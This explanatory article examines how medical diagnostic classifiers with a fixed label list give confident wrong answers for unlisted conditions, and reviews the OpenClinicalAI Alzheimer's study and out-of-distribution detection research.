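# The closed-world assumption in medical AI classifiers: what happens when a patient's condition is not on the list

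## Why a fixed list of diagnoses produces confident wrong answers

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, a photograph or a set of blood results, and assigns the patient one of several diagnoses. Its developers first choose which diagnoses it can output, a fixed set called the label list. They then collect past cases with known diagnoses and adjust the program until its outputs match. Most classifiers cannot answer outside the list, so a patient with an unlisted condition still receives a listed diagnosis, often with a high confidence score.

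This design rests on the closed-world assumption that every patient the system classifies has one of the clinical states on its list. A developer who gives the output layer slots for only three joint diseases builds in this assumption, even if they know there are more.

A hypothetical classifier for a joint pain clinic uses a patient's age, examination findings and some blood results to choose between gout, rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis, the only diagnoses on its list. A man comes in with a hot, swollen knee caused by septic arthritis, a bacterial infection inside the joint, which is not on the list. Septic arthritis looks much like gout and can destroy a joint within days.

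### Timetables and diseases

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from database logic. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) uses the example of an airline database that lists only the flights that exist. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. Any statement that cannot be proved from the database counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, however, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown.

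The closed-world convention saves a great deal of space because it leaves out false statements, which far outnumber true ones on almost any subject. But Reiter acknowledged that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. A closed-world database therefore cannot answer that a person is in one of two cities, as an open-world database can. If the only stored fact is that one of two statements is true, without specifying which one, the convention treats both as false, which contradicts the stored fact. Doctors routinely work with facts of this kind, such as "gout or an infection, can't tell yet."

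The closed-world assumption is fair for an airline's timetable because the airline decides which flights exist, but no one decides which diseases exist. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) counts more than 14,000 codes in the international catalogue of diagnoses, and merging the clinically similar ones still leaves a few thousand.

*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) states the machine learning version of the assumption as the requirement that training must already have included every class the model will encounter in use. This version has worse consequences than the database version, because a database answers "no such flight" when a flight is missing from its list, while a classifier gives the patient a different diagnosis when a disease is missing.

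The usual way of testing classifiers hides the problem. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenClinicalAI*, point out that inclusion and exclusion criteria give the training and test sets the same categories of patient. If a study of the joint classifier excludes infected knees, its accuracy figure applies to a clinic where the closed-world assumption holds.

### How softmax makes the numbers add up

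The joint classifier first computes a raw score for each diagnosis, which can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the man with the infected knee gets 2.0 for gout, 0.1 for rheumatoid arthritis and −1.0 for osteoarthritis. The last step, softmax, turns these into confidence scores between 0 and 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all three.

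| Diagnosis | Score | e to that power | Confidence | Score tripled | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gout | 2.0 | 7.39 | 83.4% | 6.0 | 99.7% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.1 | 1.11 | 12.5% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Osteoarthritis | −1.0 | 0.37 | 4.2% | −3.0 | 0.01% |

The division forces the three confidences to sum to 1, so any probability that should go to the infection goes to the listed diseases instead. The size of the top confidence may also mean little. In the right-hand columns, tripling every score raises the confidence in gout from 83% to 99.7% without any new information about the knee.

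Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from all three scores gives −8.0, −9.9 and −11.0, but the output is still 83% gout. A patient who fits gout well can therefore get the same output as one who fits nothing on the list but fits gout least badly.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives an extreme case: random noise, fed into a classifier of handwritten digits, came out as a digit with 91% confidence. The paper blames the fast-growing exponential, which makes an even split across the classes uncommon. It does not write the number off, though. Correct answers tended to have higher top confidences than wrong answers or foreign inputs, so there is some signal in it. (Some classifiers score each condition separately, as chest X-ray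 systems commonly do, and then the confidences need not sum to 1.)

### A probability with a condition attached

Is the 83% a probability, then? It can be, but of something narrower than it appears. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, show that a softmax output is a conditional probability, and the condition is the closed-world assumption itself. Write x for the patient's data, k for a diagnosis on the list, and "listed" for the event that the patient's true condition is on the list. Then:

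P(k | x) = P(k | x, listed) × P(listed | x)

The doctor wants to know the probability that a patient has a particular condition. This equals the probability of that condition given that the patient's condition is on the list, multiplied by the probability that it is on the list. Softmax supplies the first factor, but an ordinary classifier never computes the second, which amounts to setting it to 1. The formula needs no further term, because a patient whose condition is off the list has no chance of having a listed one. The exception is a patient with both kinds of condition, such as someone with gout and an infection in the same knee when only one of them is listed.

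Suppose an experienced doctor would give even odds that the man's condition is something other than the three listed diseases. Then the chance of gout is 0.83 × 0.5, or about 42%. Gout is still the best guess on the list, but it is more likely wrong than right, and the screen still shows 83%. Hsu and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which an input has a 10% chance of belonging to the training distribution and a 9% chance of both belonging to it and having the top label. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives a displayed confidence of 90%.

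The obvious repair is to estimate the missing factor and multiply by it, but according to the same paper, there is no principled way to learn that factor without examples from outside the list. The paper's method imitates the formula by splitting the network's last stage into two branches and dividing the output of one by the output of the other. This improved detection of foreign images in many of the paper's experiments, but nothing guarantees that the branches represent the two probabilities.

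Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives at 0.9 are right. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number before softmax. Dividing the knee's scores by 3 lowers the confidence for gout from 83% to 53%. Developers normally choose that number using patients whose conditions are on the list, and calibration may be excellent for such patients. But if the same classifier is used in a clinic where half the patients who score 83% have an unlisted condition, only about 42% of those answers will be right. Calibration therefore depends on the population as well as the classifier. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which calibration error grew as the test images became more corrupted, for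 several methods of estimating uncertainty.

### Confidence far from the training data

A neural network can give confident scores for a patient very unlike those in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units in these networks pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers are ReLU networks.

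The proof relies on how a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, a straight path outward from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each diagnosis's score changes at a steady rate. Unless there is an unlikely tie for the highest rate, one diagnosis's lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax gives it a confidence approaching 100%. The steady rate also explains the tripling in the table, because far enough out, going three times as far roughly triples the scores.

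To measure how far from the training data an input must be to get a confident answer, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on ten kinds of everyday objects.

A fair objection to the theorem, acknowledged in the paper that proves it, is that pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. But when the scaled noise was forced back into the allowed range, the ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Blood results don't have even that fixed maximum. A uric acid level of 7 milligrams per decilitre is about 416 micromoles per litre, and both units are common. If a laboratory switched from the first to the second without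 warning, the joint classifier would receive a number about sixty times too large, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a hesitant answer.

Several remedies exist for this failure. Temperature scaling doesn't work because it divides the scores by a fixed number, while the top score's lead grows without limit. Radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores depend on distance to the training examples, do fade to an even split far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially built extra class also stops confidence from continuing to rise. Hein and colleagues trained their networks to give even confidences on noise. This worked very well on noise, where the digit network's confidence dropped to 10%, an even split among ten digits.

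The retraining worked much less well on things that resembled the training data. The ordinary digit network averaged 82% confidence on a set of handwritten letters, and the best of the retrained versions still averaged 75%. The everyday-objects network averaged 76% on pictures from a related collection, with or without the retraining. An infected knee also resembles the training data, because it looks much like gout.

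### Unlisted, atypical, or from somewhere else

"Unfamiliar" covers at least three situations, and the right response differs between them.

The infected knee is not on the classifier's list, so every diagnosis the classifier can give is wrong. The useful response is to abstain, which means naming no diagnosis and passing the patient to a clinician or to further tests. Hsu and colleagues call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift.

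A woman with gout in the small joints of both hands may have normal uric acid on the day she is tested. Gout is on the classifier's list, but her form of it may be nearly absent from the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro describes as a hole in the training distribution. The classifier may well output rheumatoid arthritis. Abstaining is still sensible, but unlike in cases where the disease is missing from the list, it gives up a chance at the correct answer. More training examples of unusual gout might help her, but a longer list would not.

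The last situation affects whole populations. The patients have listed diseases in their usual forms, but the new clinic uses a different blood analyser, or it is a village practice where osteoarthritis is far more common than in the specialist hospital that supplied the training data. Any such difference between the conditions of development and use is called a distribution shift. When disease frequency changes, the same finding can mean something different. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is a nuisance on a European summer holiday but may lead to malaria in some parts of Africa. Flagging every patient from the village as unlike the training data would be useless, so the clinic needs a classifier adjusted to its own patients.

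Researchers categorize unfamiliar inputs in different ways. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) separates inputs unrelated to the task (an MRI scan sent to an X-ray model), inputs prepared or acquired incorrectly (a side view sent to a model for frontal views), and unseen diseases. It has no separate category for atypical cases of a listed disease, which are perhaps the hardest to define, since every patient is atypical in some respect.

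External validation means testing a finished model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data. It is the standard check for problems that appear when a model is used on a different population. But if the new institutions also send only patients with listed conditions, the model can perform well in the study without being tested on an unlisted condition such as the infected knee.

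### Detecting patients who do not fit

Two research fields work on the missing factor in the formula. Open-set recognition aims to classify inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent from the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how much an input differs from the training data, for whatever reason, so that someone can flag it. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that the two overlap heavily in practice and that simple scores remain competitive with elaborate ones. It also notes that benchmarks usually create unknowns by holding out classes of ordinary photographs, whereas unknown seizures in the clinic are physiologically ambiguous or rare. Such seizures are called near-OOD because they closely resemble the training data, while a photograph of a chair sent to a seizure classifier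 is far-OOD and much easier to catch.

Most methods compute one number per input and compare it with a threshold. The number can be the top softmax confidence, the distance from the training cases in the network's internal features (the intermediate quantities from which it computes its scores), or the "energy" (the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by). Energy reflects the overall level of the scores, which the division removes. Subtracting 10 from each of the knee's original scores lowers the energy from about 2.2 to −7.8, but softmax gives 83% both times. Other methods, such as OpenMax, estimate a probability for "unknown" directly.

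Judging any of these takes three measures: sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the test correctly rules out. If the joint classifier identifies 90 of 100 gout patients and rules out gout in 80 of 100 other patients, its sensitivity for gout is 90% and its specificity is 80%. If those other patients all have rheumatoid arthritis or osteoarthritis, the specificity figure does not cover infected knees at all. Both measures change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on one. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) explains that, for OOD detection, AUROC is the chance that a random familiar case gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one.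 It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Bhatti and colleagues tested the standard scores on small photographs, with six classes known and four held out. With top softmax confidence as the score, ResNet-50, an older image network, reached an AUROC of 0.60, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, reached 0.84. The energy score did a little better with both, at 0.65 and 0.87. To reject 95% of the unknown pictures using softmax confidence, the ResNet-50 system also had to reject 87% of the known ones. The CLIP system had to reject 40%, which is much better but would still overwhelm a clinic.

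Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no better scoring rule will fix this. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate the listed classes from one another. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance in its internal features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because nothing in training had required features that tell a cat from a dog. By the same reasoning, training the joint classifier to separate gout from rheumatoid arthritis does not require it to learn what separates gout from infection. If that information never reaches the internal features, no score computed from them can recover it.

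Low confidence is also ambiguous. It measures doubt about which label fits, and Li and colleagues distinguish this from doubt about whether any label fits. A patient whose symptoms fall between gout and rheumatoid arthritis gets a low confidence score even though the correct diagnosis is on the list. The infected knee gets a high score even though its diagnosis is not. Across 14 image models, thresholds on confidence-type scores that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a clinic saw similar rates among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with unlisted conditions, the system would flag 45 of the 900 patients with listed conditions and fewer than 40 of the 100 with unlisted ones.

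The argument is strongest for narrow classifiers because, as the CLIP result shows, networks pretrained on broad data also learn features that their final task doesn't require. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining helps, but report that on a hard near-OOD comparison, even the largest model they tried left an error of over 5% that no scoring rule could remove.

The researchers also tested adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. How well a fourth box worked for the joint clinic would therefore depend on which other diseases the developers thought to put in it.

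### When to abstain

The oldest rule for abstention predates all of this. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way to trade errors against refusals. In the cost-based form that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to the same paper, the system abstains whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If the confidence in the top diagnosis is c, the chance of error is 1 − c, and the expected cost of answering is (1 − c) times the cost of an error. A line of algebra then gives the rule:

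Abstain when c < 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a wrong diagnosis in the joint clinic does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. The confidence threshold for giving a diagnosis is then 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. At 83% confidence, the expected harm of giving one is 0.17 × 10 = 1.7, compared with 1 for a referral, so the classifier abstains and the man with the infected knee sees a specialist.

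Chow's rule treats c, the classifier's estimated probability for its chosen diagnosis, as the true chance of being right, and assumes that all the classes are known in advance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that even ordinary errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help when the estimates for listed conditions are somewhat off, but they don't account for the chance that the patient's condition is not on the list.

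With the tripled scores, confidence in gout is 99.7%, far above the threshold, and the expected cost of answering under the rule is about 0.03. But if there is still an even chance that the man's condition is on the list, the true chance of gout is about 50% and the true expected cost is about 5, five times the cost of a referral. Raising the threshold to 99% would mean referring many more patients with plain gout, and this man would still be sent home with a gout diagnosis because his score exceeds even that threshold.

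## An Alzheimer's classifier given patients with milder memory problems

Mild cognitive impairment falls between normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease. A person with it has a measurable decline in memory or thinking but still manages daily life. Some people worry about their memory even earlier, while they still score normally on tests. Many research classifiers for Alzheimer's have no label for either group. Their only labels are Alzheimer's and normal cognition, and the studies that test them leave out everyone else.

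In a 2021 preprint, Huang and colleagues put these patients back in. They built a benchmark called Clinical AIBench and a diagnostic system called OpenClinicalAI, which can answer "unknown" and pass the patient to a clinician. Their 2023 revision compared OpenClinicalAI with more rival systems. All the data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study that follows volunteers with repeated scans, laboratory tests and memory tests.

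The benchmark covers 9,593 visits by 2,127 people. The training set included only visits with a diagnosis of Alzheimer's (1,781) or normal cognition (2,205). The test set had 5,353 visits: 305 with Alzheimer's, 411 with normal cognition, 4,357 with mild cognitive impairment and 280 with a memory concern. So 4,637 of the test visits, or 86.6%, had a condition that was not in the training set, and the only correct output for them was "unknown".

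### Too many diagnoses, or too few

The main baseline was typical of work in the field. A pretrained image network called DenseNet turned slices of an MRI scan into numerical features, and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, classified them. The baseline's AUROC for Alzheimer's was 0.978 on Alzheimer's and normal visits alone, but 0.840 on the full test set.

This drop can occur without any change in the model, because the comparison group changed. In the closed test, Alzheimer's visits only had to score higher than normal ones, but in the open test they had to score higher than visits of every other kind. Only about 8% of those other visits were normal. Most of the rest were by people with mild impairment, whose brains may already show some of the shrinkage seen in Alzheimer's.

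An AUROC of 0.840 still means that the scores rank patients fairly well. Problems arise when the system has to turn those scores into answers. The simplest method is to output "unknown" whenever the top confidence falls below a threshold, and two of the systems in the 2023 comparison failed at this in opposite ways. The table shows the share of each group that a system handled correctly, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the three shares. The multimodal model combines MRI with basic patient information and cognitive scores.

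| System | Alzheimer's | Normal | Unlisted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI baseline with threshold | 54.8% | 33.3% | 88.9% | 59% |
| Multimodal model with threshold | 91.9% | 90.0% | 14.6% | 66% |
| Multimodal model with OpenMax | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.0% | 66% |
| OpenClinicalAI without OpenMax | 93.3% | 76.8% | 34.3% | 68% |
| OpenClinicalAI | 84.9% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 87% |
| "Unknown" for everyone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

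The multimodal model recognised nearly all the patients it was built for, but it also classified 85 of every 100 unlisted patients as either healthy or having Alzheimer's. Five other MRI models did even worse, flagging between 0.04% and 10.3% of visits by unlisted patients. The MRI baseline caught most unlisted patients, but only because it left so many patients unclassified. It missed two thirds of the healthy people and almost half of those with Alzheimer's.

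Part of this contrast may come from the threshold. The preprint used 0.95, but the same threshold can be strict for one model and lax for another, because models differ in how extreme their confidence scores are. With a lower threshold, the MRI baseline would have given more diagnoses, including more wrong ones. The systems also had different information to work with. The MRI models could not use the 744 test visits without a scan, and their inputs did not include memory tests.

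### How OpenMax makes room for "unknown"

OpenClinicalAI's main defence is OpenMax, which replaces softmax. Bendale and Boult designed it for photographs in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). OpenMax moves some of the probability from the listed classes to an extra "unknown" output when an input lies unusually far from the training examples of its highest-scoring class.

The preparation happens after training and needs no examples of unknown classes. For each class, the developers collect the training examples that the network classified correctly and average their raw scores across all classes. This average is the class mean. They then measure how far each of those examples lies from the mean and keep only the largest distances, 20 per class in Bendale and Boult's experiments. To these they fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest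 flood in a century. It gives the chance that a distance d is too large for a genuine member of the class:

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

Here τ, λ and κ are the fitted position, scale and shape of the curve. W is close to 0 for an input near the class mean and approaches 1 as the input moves away from it.

When a new patient arrives, the system ranks the classes by raw score and multiplies each of the top α scores by a weight. For the class ranked i, Huang and colleagues write the weight as:

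ω = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × W(d)

The system adds up the amounts removed from the scores and uses the total as the raw score for "unknown". It then applies softmax to the listed classes and "unknown" together.

Suppose a patient gets raw scores of 4.0 for Alzheimer's and 1.0 for normal. Ordinary softmax gives Alzheimer's 95.3%, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.95. But the patient lies far from the Alzheimer's mean, with W = 0.9. With α = 2, the weight for the top class is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the Alzheimer's score falls to 2.2 and the 1.8 subtracted from it becomes the score for "unknown". The lower-ranked class keeps its full score. Softmax over 2.2, 1.0 and 1.8 now gives Alzheimer's 51%, normal 15% and unknown 34%. Alzheimer's still ranks first, but its probability is now well below the threshold for reporting it.

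Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object. Of these images, 50,000 showed known kinds, 15,000 showed kinds the network had never seen, and 15,000 were artificial images built to fool it. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a modest gain of about 4% of the total. They also warned that OpenMax will probably not reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as a new species of shark, so they kept an ordinary confidence threshold.

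Mild cognitive impairment is this kind of close neighbour, and the results in the table support the warning. Adding OpenMax to the multimodal model raised the share of unlisted visits it caught from 14.6% to 58.0%. But the model also stopped recognising about a fifth of the Alzheimer's patients and a quarter of the healthy people it had previously recognised, and the average stayed at 66%. OpenMax made the model reject more visits without making it better at distinguishing listed from unlisted ones.

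### Fourteen clinical measurements

In their preprint, Huang and colleagues modified OpenMax to measure distance on 14 clinical indicators instead of the network's raw scores. A network trained only to separate Alzheimer's from normal cognition may discard information that would reveal a third condition, so its raw scores may be little help in detecting one. The indicators, chosen with the help of diagnostic guidelines, include standard memory tests, a questionnaire about noticed changes in thinking, and a history of psychiatric or other neurological illness.

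Each indicator has an expected range for each listed class, and several indicators have a gap between the ranges. On the Clinical Dementia Rating, which adds up a clinician's ratings of memory, judgement and daily functioning, the range is 0 for normal cognition and 2 to 18 for Alzheimer's, so a patient who scores 1 fits neither. On the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test scored out of 30, normal is 26 to 30 and Alzheimer's is 23 or below. The gap is wider on the 12-item questionnaire, where the range is 12 to 13.6 for normal cognition and 32.2 to 60 for Alzheimer's, so people who are only worried about their memory could score in between.

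The preprint's method also groups similar patients within each class and gives each group its own centre, instead of using one mean per class, so a patient with an unusual form of Alzheimer's doesn't have to resemble the average case. An optional step lowers the probability of a listed class when the patient's distance exceeds a cut-off, and adds the amount removed to "unknown". If the patient in the example exceeded the Alzheimer's cut-off by 70% and the normal cut-off by more than 100%, the probability of Alzheimer's would fall from 51% to 15%, normal would fall to zero, and "unknown" would rise to 85%.

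This is a sensible design, but it makes the test easier than it looks. ADNI's clinicians used some of the same scales, including the Clinical Dementia Rating, to decide which participants had mild impairment. A detector that flags scores between the normal and Alzheimer's ranges therefore comes close to applying the definition of the group it is supposed to discover.

As another safeguard, OpenClinicalAI's network is trained to reconstruct the patient's data from its internal features as well as classify the patient, so it tends to keep information that isn't needed to tell the two labels apart. Without OpenMax, however, the system caught only 33.3% of unlisted visits in the preprint and 34.3% in the 2023 version.

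### Ordering more tests before abstaining

Under Chow's rule, a classifier either answers or refers the patient. OpenClinicalAI can also recommend another test, which Bendale and Boult had suggested as one way to handle a rejected input.

The system starts with the patient's age, family history, medical history, symptoms and records of earlier visits, gathered in a consultation. From these it computes probabilities for Alzheimer's, normal and unknown, plus a score for each of 12 further examinations. If Alzheimer's or normal reaches 0.95, or unknown reaches 0.8, it outputs that label. Otherwise it requests the examinations that the hospital can perform and whose scores pass their own thresholds, adds the results and calculates again. If no examination qualifies, it requests the cheapest common one not yet done. When no available examinations remain, it outputs "unknown". A patient can therefore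 be labelled unknown either because the probability of unknown reached 0.8 or because the tests ran out.

Huang and colleagues taught the system which examinations to order by comparing its output on past visits with and without each examination, rather than by having it copy doctors' choices. An examination counted as worth ordering if it raised the probability of the correct label and lowered the others. All the training visits were by people with Alzheimer's or normal cognition, so the system never learned which examination best shows that a patient has neither.

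For most people the loop was short. In 3,204 of the 5,353 test visits it stopped after the consultation and a set of standard cognitive scales. Only 31% of visits needed an MRI scan, which the MRI models require for everyone. But the burden fell unevenly:

| Examination | Listed patients | Unlisted patients |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scan | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| PET scan of glucose use | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| PET scan of amyloid protein | 5.9% | 8.7% |
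| Gene analysis | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Spinal fluid analysis | 0.3% | 5.1% |

The system requested spinal fluid analysis, which requires a needle in the lower back, at 240 visits. All but two of those visits were by people with mild impairment or a memory concern. This follows from the design, since the system keeps requesting tests to confirm a listed condition until it has none left to request. Some of these tests might be useful to the clinician who takes over. But the burden of abstaining includes everything the patient went through beforehand, and a threshold based only on the referral will underestimate it.

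The experiment replayed existing records, so no patient had a test because of OpenClinicalAI. When a record lacked the requested result, the system treated the hospital as unable to perform that test and looked for another. It did this 14,654 times, nearly three times per visit. But a result can be missing from a research record for other reasons, such as a volunteer declining a test that involves a needle.

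*ProMUSE* (2026) also tests in stages, starting with clinical data and adding MRI only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In one experiment, it classified half the samples without a scan. However, it always chooses between two listed states, such as normal cognition and mild impairment, so more data can reduce its uncertainty but cannot lead it to conclude that neither label fits.

### How much is 94% worth?

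OpenClinicalAI's overall accuracy on the open test was 92.5%. A program that labeled every visit "unknown" would score 86.6%. The MRI baseline's rates, applied to the same mix of patients, give an accuracy of about 83%, which is lower than that program's.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one group makes up most of the test, and the average in the first table is fairer. On that average, the program that always answers "unknown" scores 33% and OpenClinicalAI scores 87%. That is about 20 points above the best of the systems it was compared with there, so the improvement is real within this dataset.

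Converted from percentages to visits, the results show what a clinic would get from OpenClinicalAI. It correctly identified 259 Alzheimer's visits and 334 normal ones, but it also gave a listed label to 280 visits by people with unlisted conditions, so 32% of its 873 diagnoses were wrong. It sent the remaining visits, 84% of the total, to a clinician. It caught 94% of the visits by people with unlisted conditions, but that group was so large that the missed 6% came to almost as many visits as the whole Alzheimer's group in the test.

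The benchmark has that mix partly because most of the listed visits had gone into the training set. In the full ADNI data, 48% of visits are unlisted. With that mix and the same rates, about 6% of the diagnoses would be wrong and just over half the visits would go to a clinician. Only the mix differs between the two calculations, so a hospital would need to know roughly how many of its own patients have unlisted conditions to tell which figure to expect.

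Both versions of the paper state that 85% of the Alzheimer's and normal participants went to training, 5% to validation and 20% to testing, which adds up to 110%. This looks like a writing error, since the preprint's supplement describes a random split of 80%, 5% and 15%, and the visit counts agree with that.

The overlap between the training, validation and test sets matters more. Their sizes add up to 2,558 people, 431 more than took part. Huang and colleagues explain that a person whose diagnosis changed can appear in more than one set, for example with mild impairment in the test set and Alzheimer's in the training set. This probably made the unlisted patients harder to detect, because the network had already learned to classify some of them, at a later age, as Alzheimer's patients. The overlap also means that the network was not tested only on new people. The confidence intervals treat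 repeated visits by one person as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

The larger doubt is whether the results hold outside ADNI. Of the participants, 92% were white and 81% had at least 14 years of education. The 2023 version repeats the preprint's main results on the same test visits, so it isn't a replication. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs data collected to ADNI's standards, and that only a prospective trial, which follows new patients over time, could prove its effectiveness.

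The preprint also makes no comparison with clinicians. It argues that none was necessary because the system is nearly perfect on Alzheimer's and normal visits and hands over only the difficult cases. This is unconvincing, because the design depends on what happens after the handover, and sending 84% of the patients to a senior clinician saves that clinician little work.

### Unknown, or somewhere in between?

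Mild cognitive impairment is a strange choice of unknown condition. Doctors know it well, and the dataset includes thousands of visits by patients who have it. Unlike the septic knee in the previous section, it is also often a stage between the two states the system was trained on, normal cognition and Alzheimer's. Some ADNI participants progressed from the first to the second during the study.

For patients with milder memory problems, it isn't clear which of a classifier's answers are mistakes. Katako, Shelton and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning identified an Alzheimer's disease-related FDG-PET pattern*, trained five classifiers to separate Alzheimer's from normal cognition using PET scans of glucose use in the brain. They then applied them to 241 ADNI participants with mild impairment, 55 of whom later developed Alzheimer's. The classifiers gave the Alzheimer's label to 56–67%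 of those 55, and to 20–28% of the people who did not develop it over at least three years. All of these labels would count as errors in Clinical AIBench. But to a patient, an "Alzheimer's" answer that is two years early is very different from one that never comes true, and an answer of "unknown" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Other researchers have divided the same data differently. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) treats normal cognition and memory concerns as the familiar classes, and every stage from early mild impairment to Alzheimer's as unfamiliar. Compared with the other benchmark, memory concerns have moved onto the list and Alzheimer's has moved off it. Neither choice is wrong, but the detection rate partly depends on where the experimenters divide the continuum.

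The most direct remedy would be to add mild impairment to the label list, since ADNI has more than enough examples. *ProMUSE* does include it, and notes that it is hard to pinpoint because its features overlap with those of the categories on either side. Adding labels also creates new boundaries. ADNI already divides mild impairment into early and late, and some patients will fall between those too. A score for how far the decline has progressed, with a margin of error, would suit a gradual condition better than any set of categories, but it would not help a patient with a different disease.

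### Lewy body disease as the missing label

A harder test would use a dementia that is not a milder form of Alzheimer's, such as Lewy body disease, in which clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein build up in the brain. Patients may have visual hallucinations and movement problems like those of Parkinson's disease, but they also lose memory and other mental abilities, and doctors often mistake the illness for Alzheimer's.

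OpenClinicalAI's indicators would probably be less helpful here. Most of them measure how severe the decline is, and a person with advanced Lewy body dementia can have scores well within the Alzheimer's range. The entry for other neurological illness might identify someone already diagnosed with Parkinson's. Clinical AIBench can't be used to test this, because its only unlisted groups are people with mild impairment and people with memory concern.

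Katako and colleagues applied their classifiers to people whom a memory clinic in Winnipeg had sent for PET scans and whose diagnoses became clear later. Depending on the method, the classifiers gave the Alzheimer's label to 28 to 32 of the 37 patients who turned out to have Alzheimer's, and to 16 or 17 of the 19 who turned out to have Lewy body dementia or the closely related dementia of Parkinson's disease. The classifiers were therefore at least as likely to give the label to patients in the second group as to those who had Alzheimer's.

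Lau, Beheshti and colleagues (2021) found the same with other conditions in a follow-up, *Alzheimer's Disease-Related Metabolic Pattern in Diverse Forms of Neurodegenerative Diseases*. They tested the best of those classifiers on 47 patients from a neuropsychiatric clinic, chosen because their symptoms didn't fit a single disease. It labelled 18 of the 27 patients with dementia as Alzheimer's-like, including five of the six with primary progressive aphasia, a disorder that first affects language. It gave that label to only two of the 20 without dementia, including one of the eight with mild impairment.

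Lau and colleagues conclude that different dementias share a pattern of reduced glucose use. That is plausible, and some patients may have had two diseases at once, which often only an autopsy can confirm. But training a classifier on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people doesn't teach it to distinguish Alzheimer's from other dementias. Its "Alzheimer's" output may mean little more than "dementia", because all the dementia patients in the training data had Alzheimer's.

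A recent study shows how hard it is to detect Lewy body disease when it is not on a classifier's list. In *Domain-Adaptive Diagnosis of Lewy Body Disease with Transferability Aware Transformer*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ADNI brain scans to separate normal cognition from mild impairment, then tested it on a British-led collection of 106 people, 77 of them with Lewy body disease. If the network's output was too evenly split between its two labels, the system classified the person as having Lewy body disease.

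The measure of evenness was entropy, which depends only on the top confidence when there are two labels. The cut-off of 0.8 flags a patient when neither label gets more than about 76%.

The system flagged 14.5% of the Lewy body patients. With a cut-off of 0.7, which corresponds to a top confidence of about 81%, it flagged 54.1%. But the share of healthy people it recognised fell from 66.7% to 47.8%, and the share of mildly impaired people from 88.9% to 77.7%. These last figures are based on 23 and 6 people. An even split between "normal" and "mildly impaired" indicates uncertainty about how impaired someone is, and there is no particular reason to expect Lewy body disease to produce one.

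The training method may have made detection even harder. The two collections came from different scanners, so Yu and colleagues added the new scans to the training data, without their diagnoses, and trained the network to use features that look alike in both. This helps a classifier handle scans from a new scanner. But almost three quarters of the new scans came from people with Lewy body disease, so the method probably also made their brains look more like the normal and mildly impaired ones the network was trained to recognise.

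## Skin cancer algorithms tested on lesion types missing from their training data

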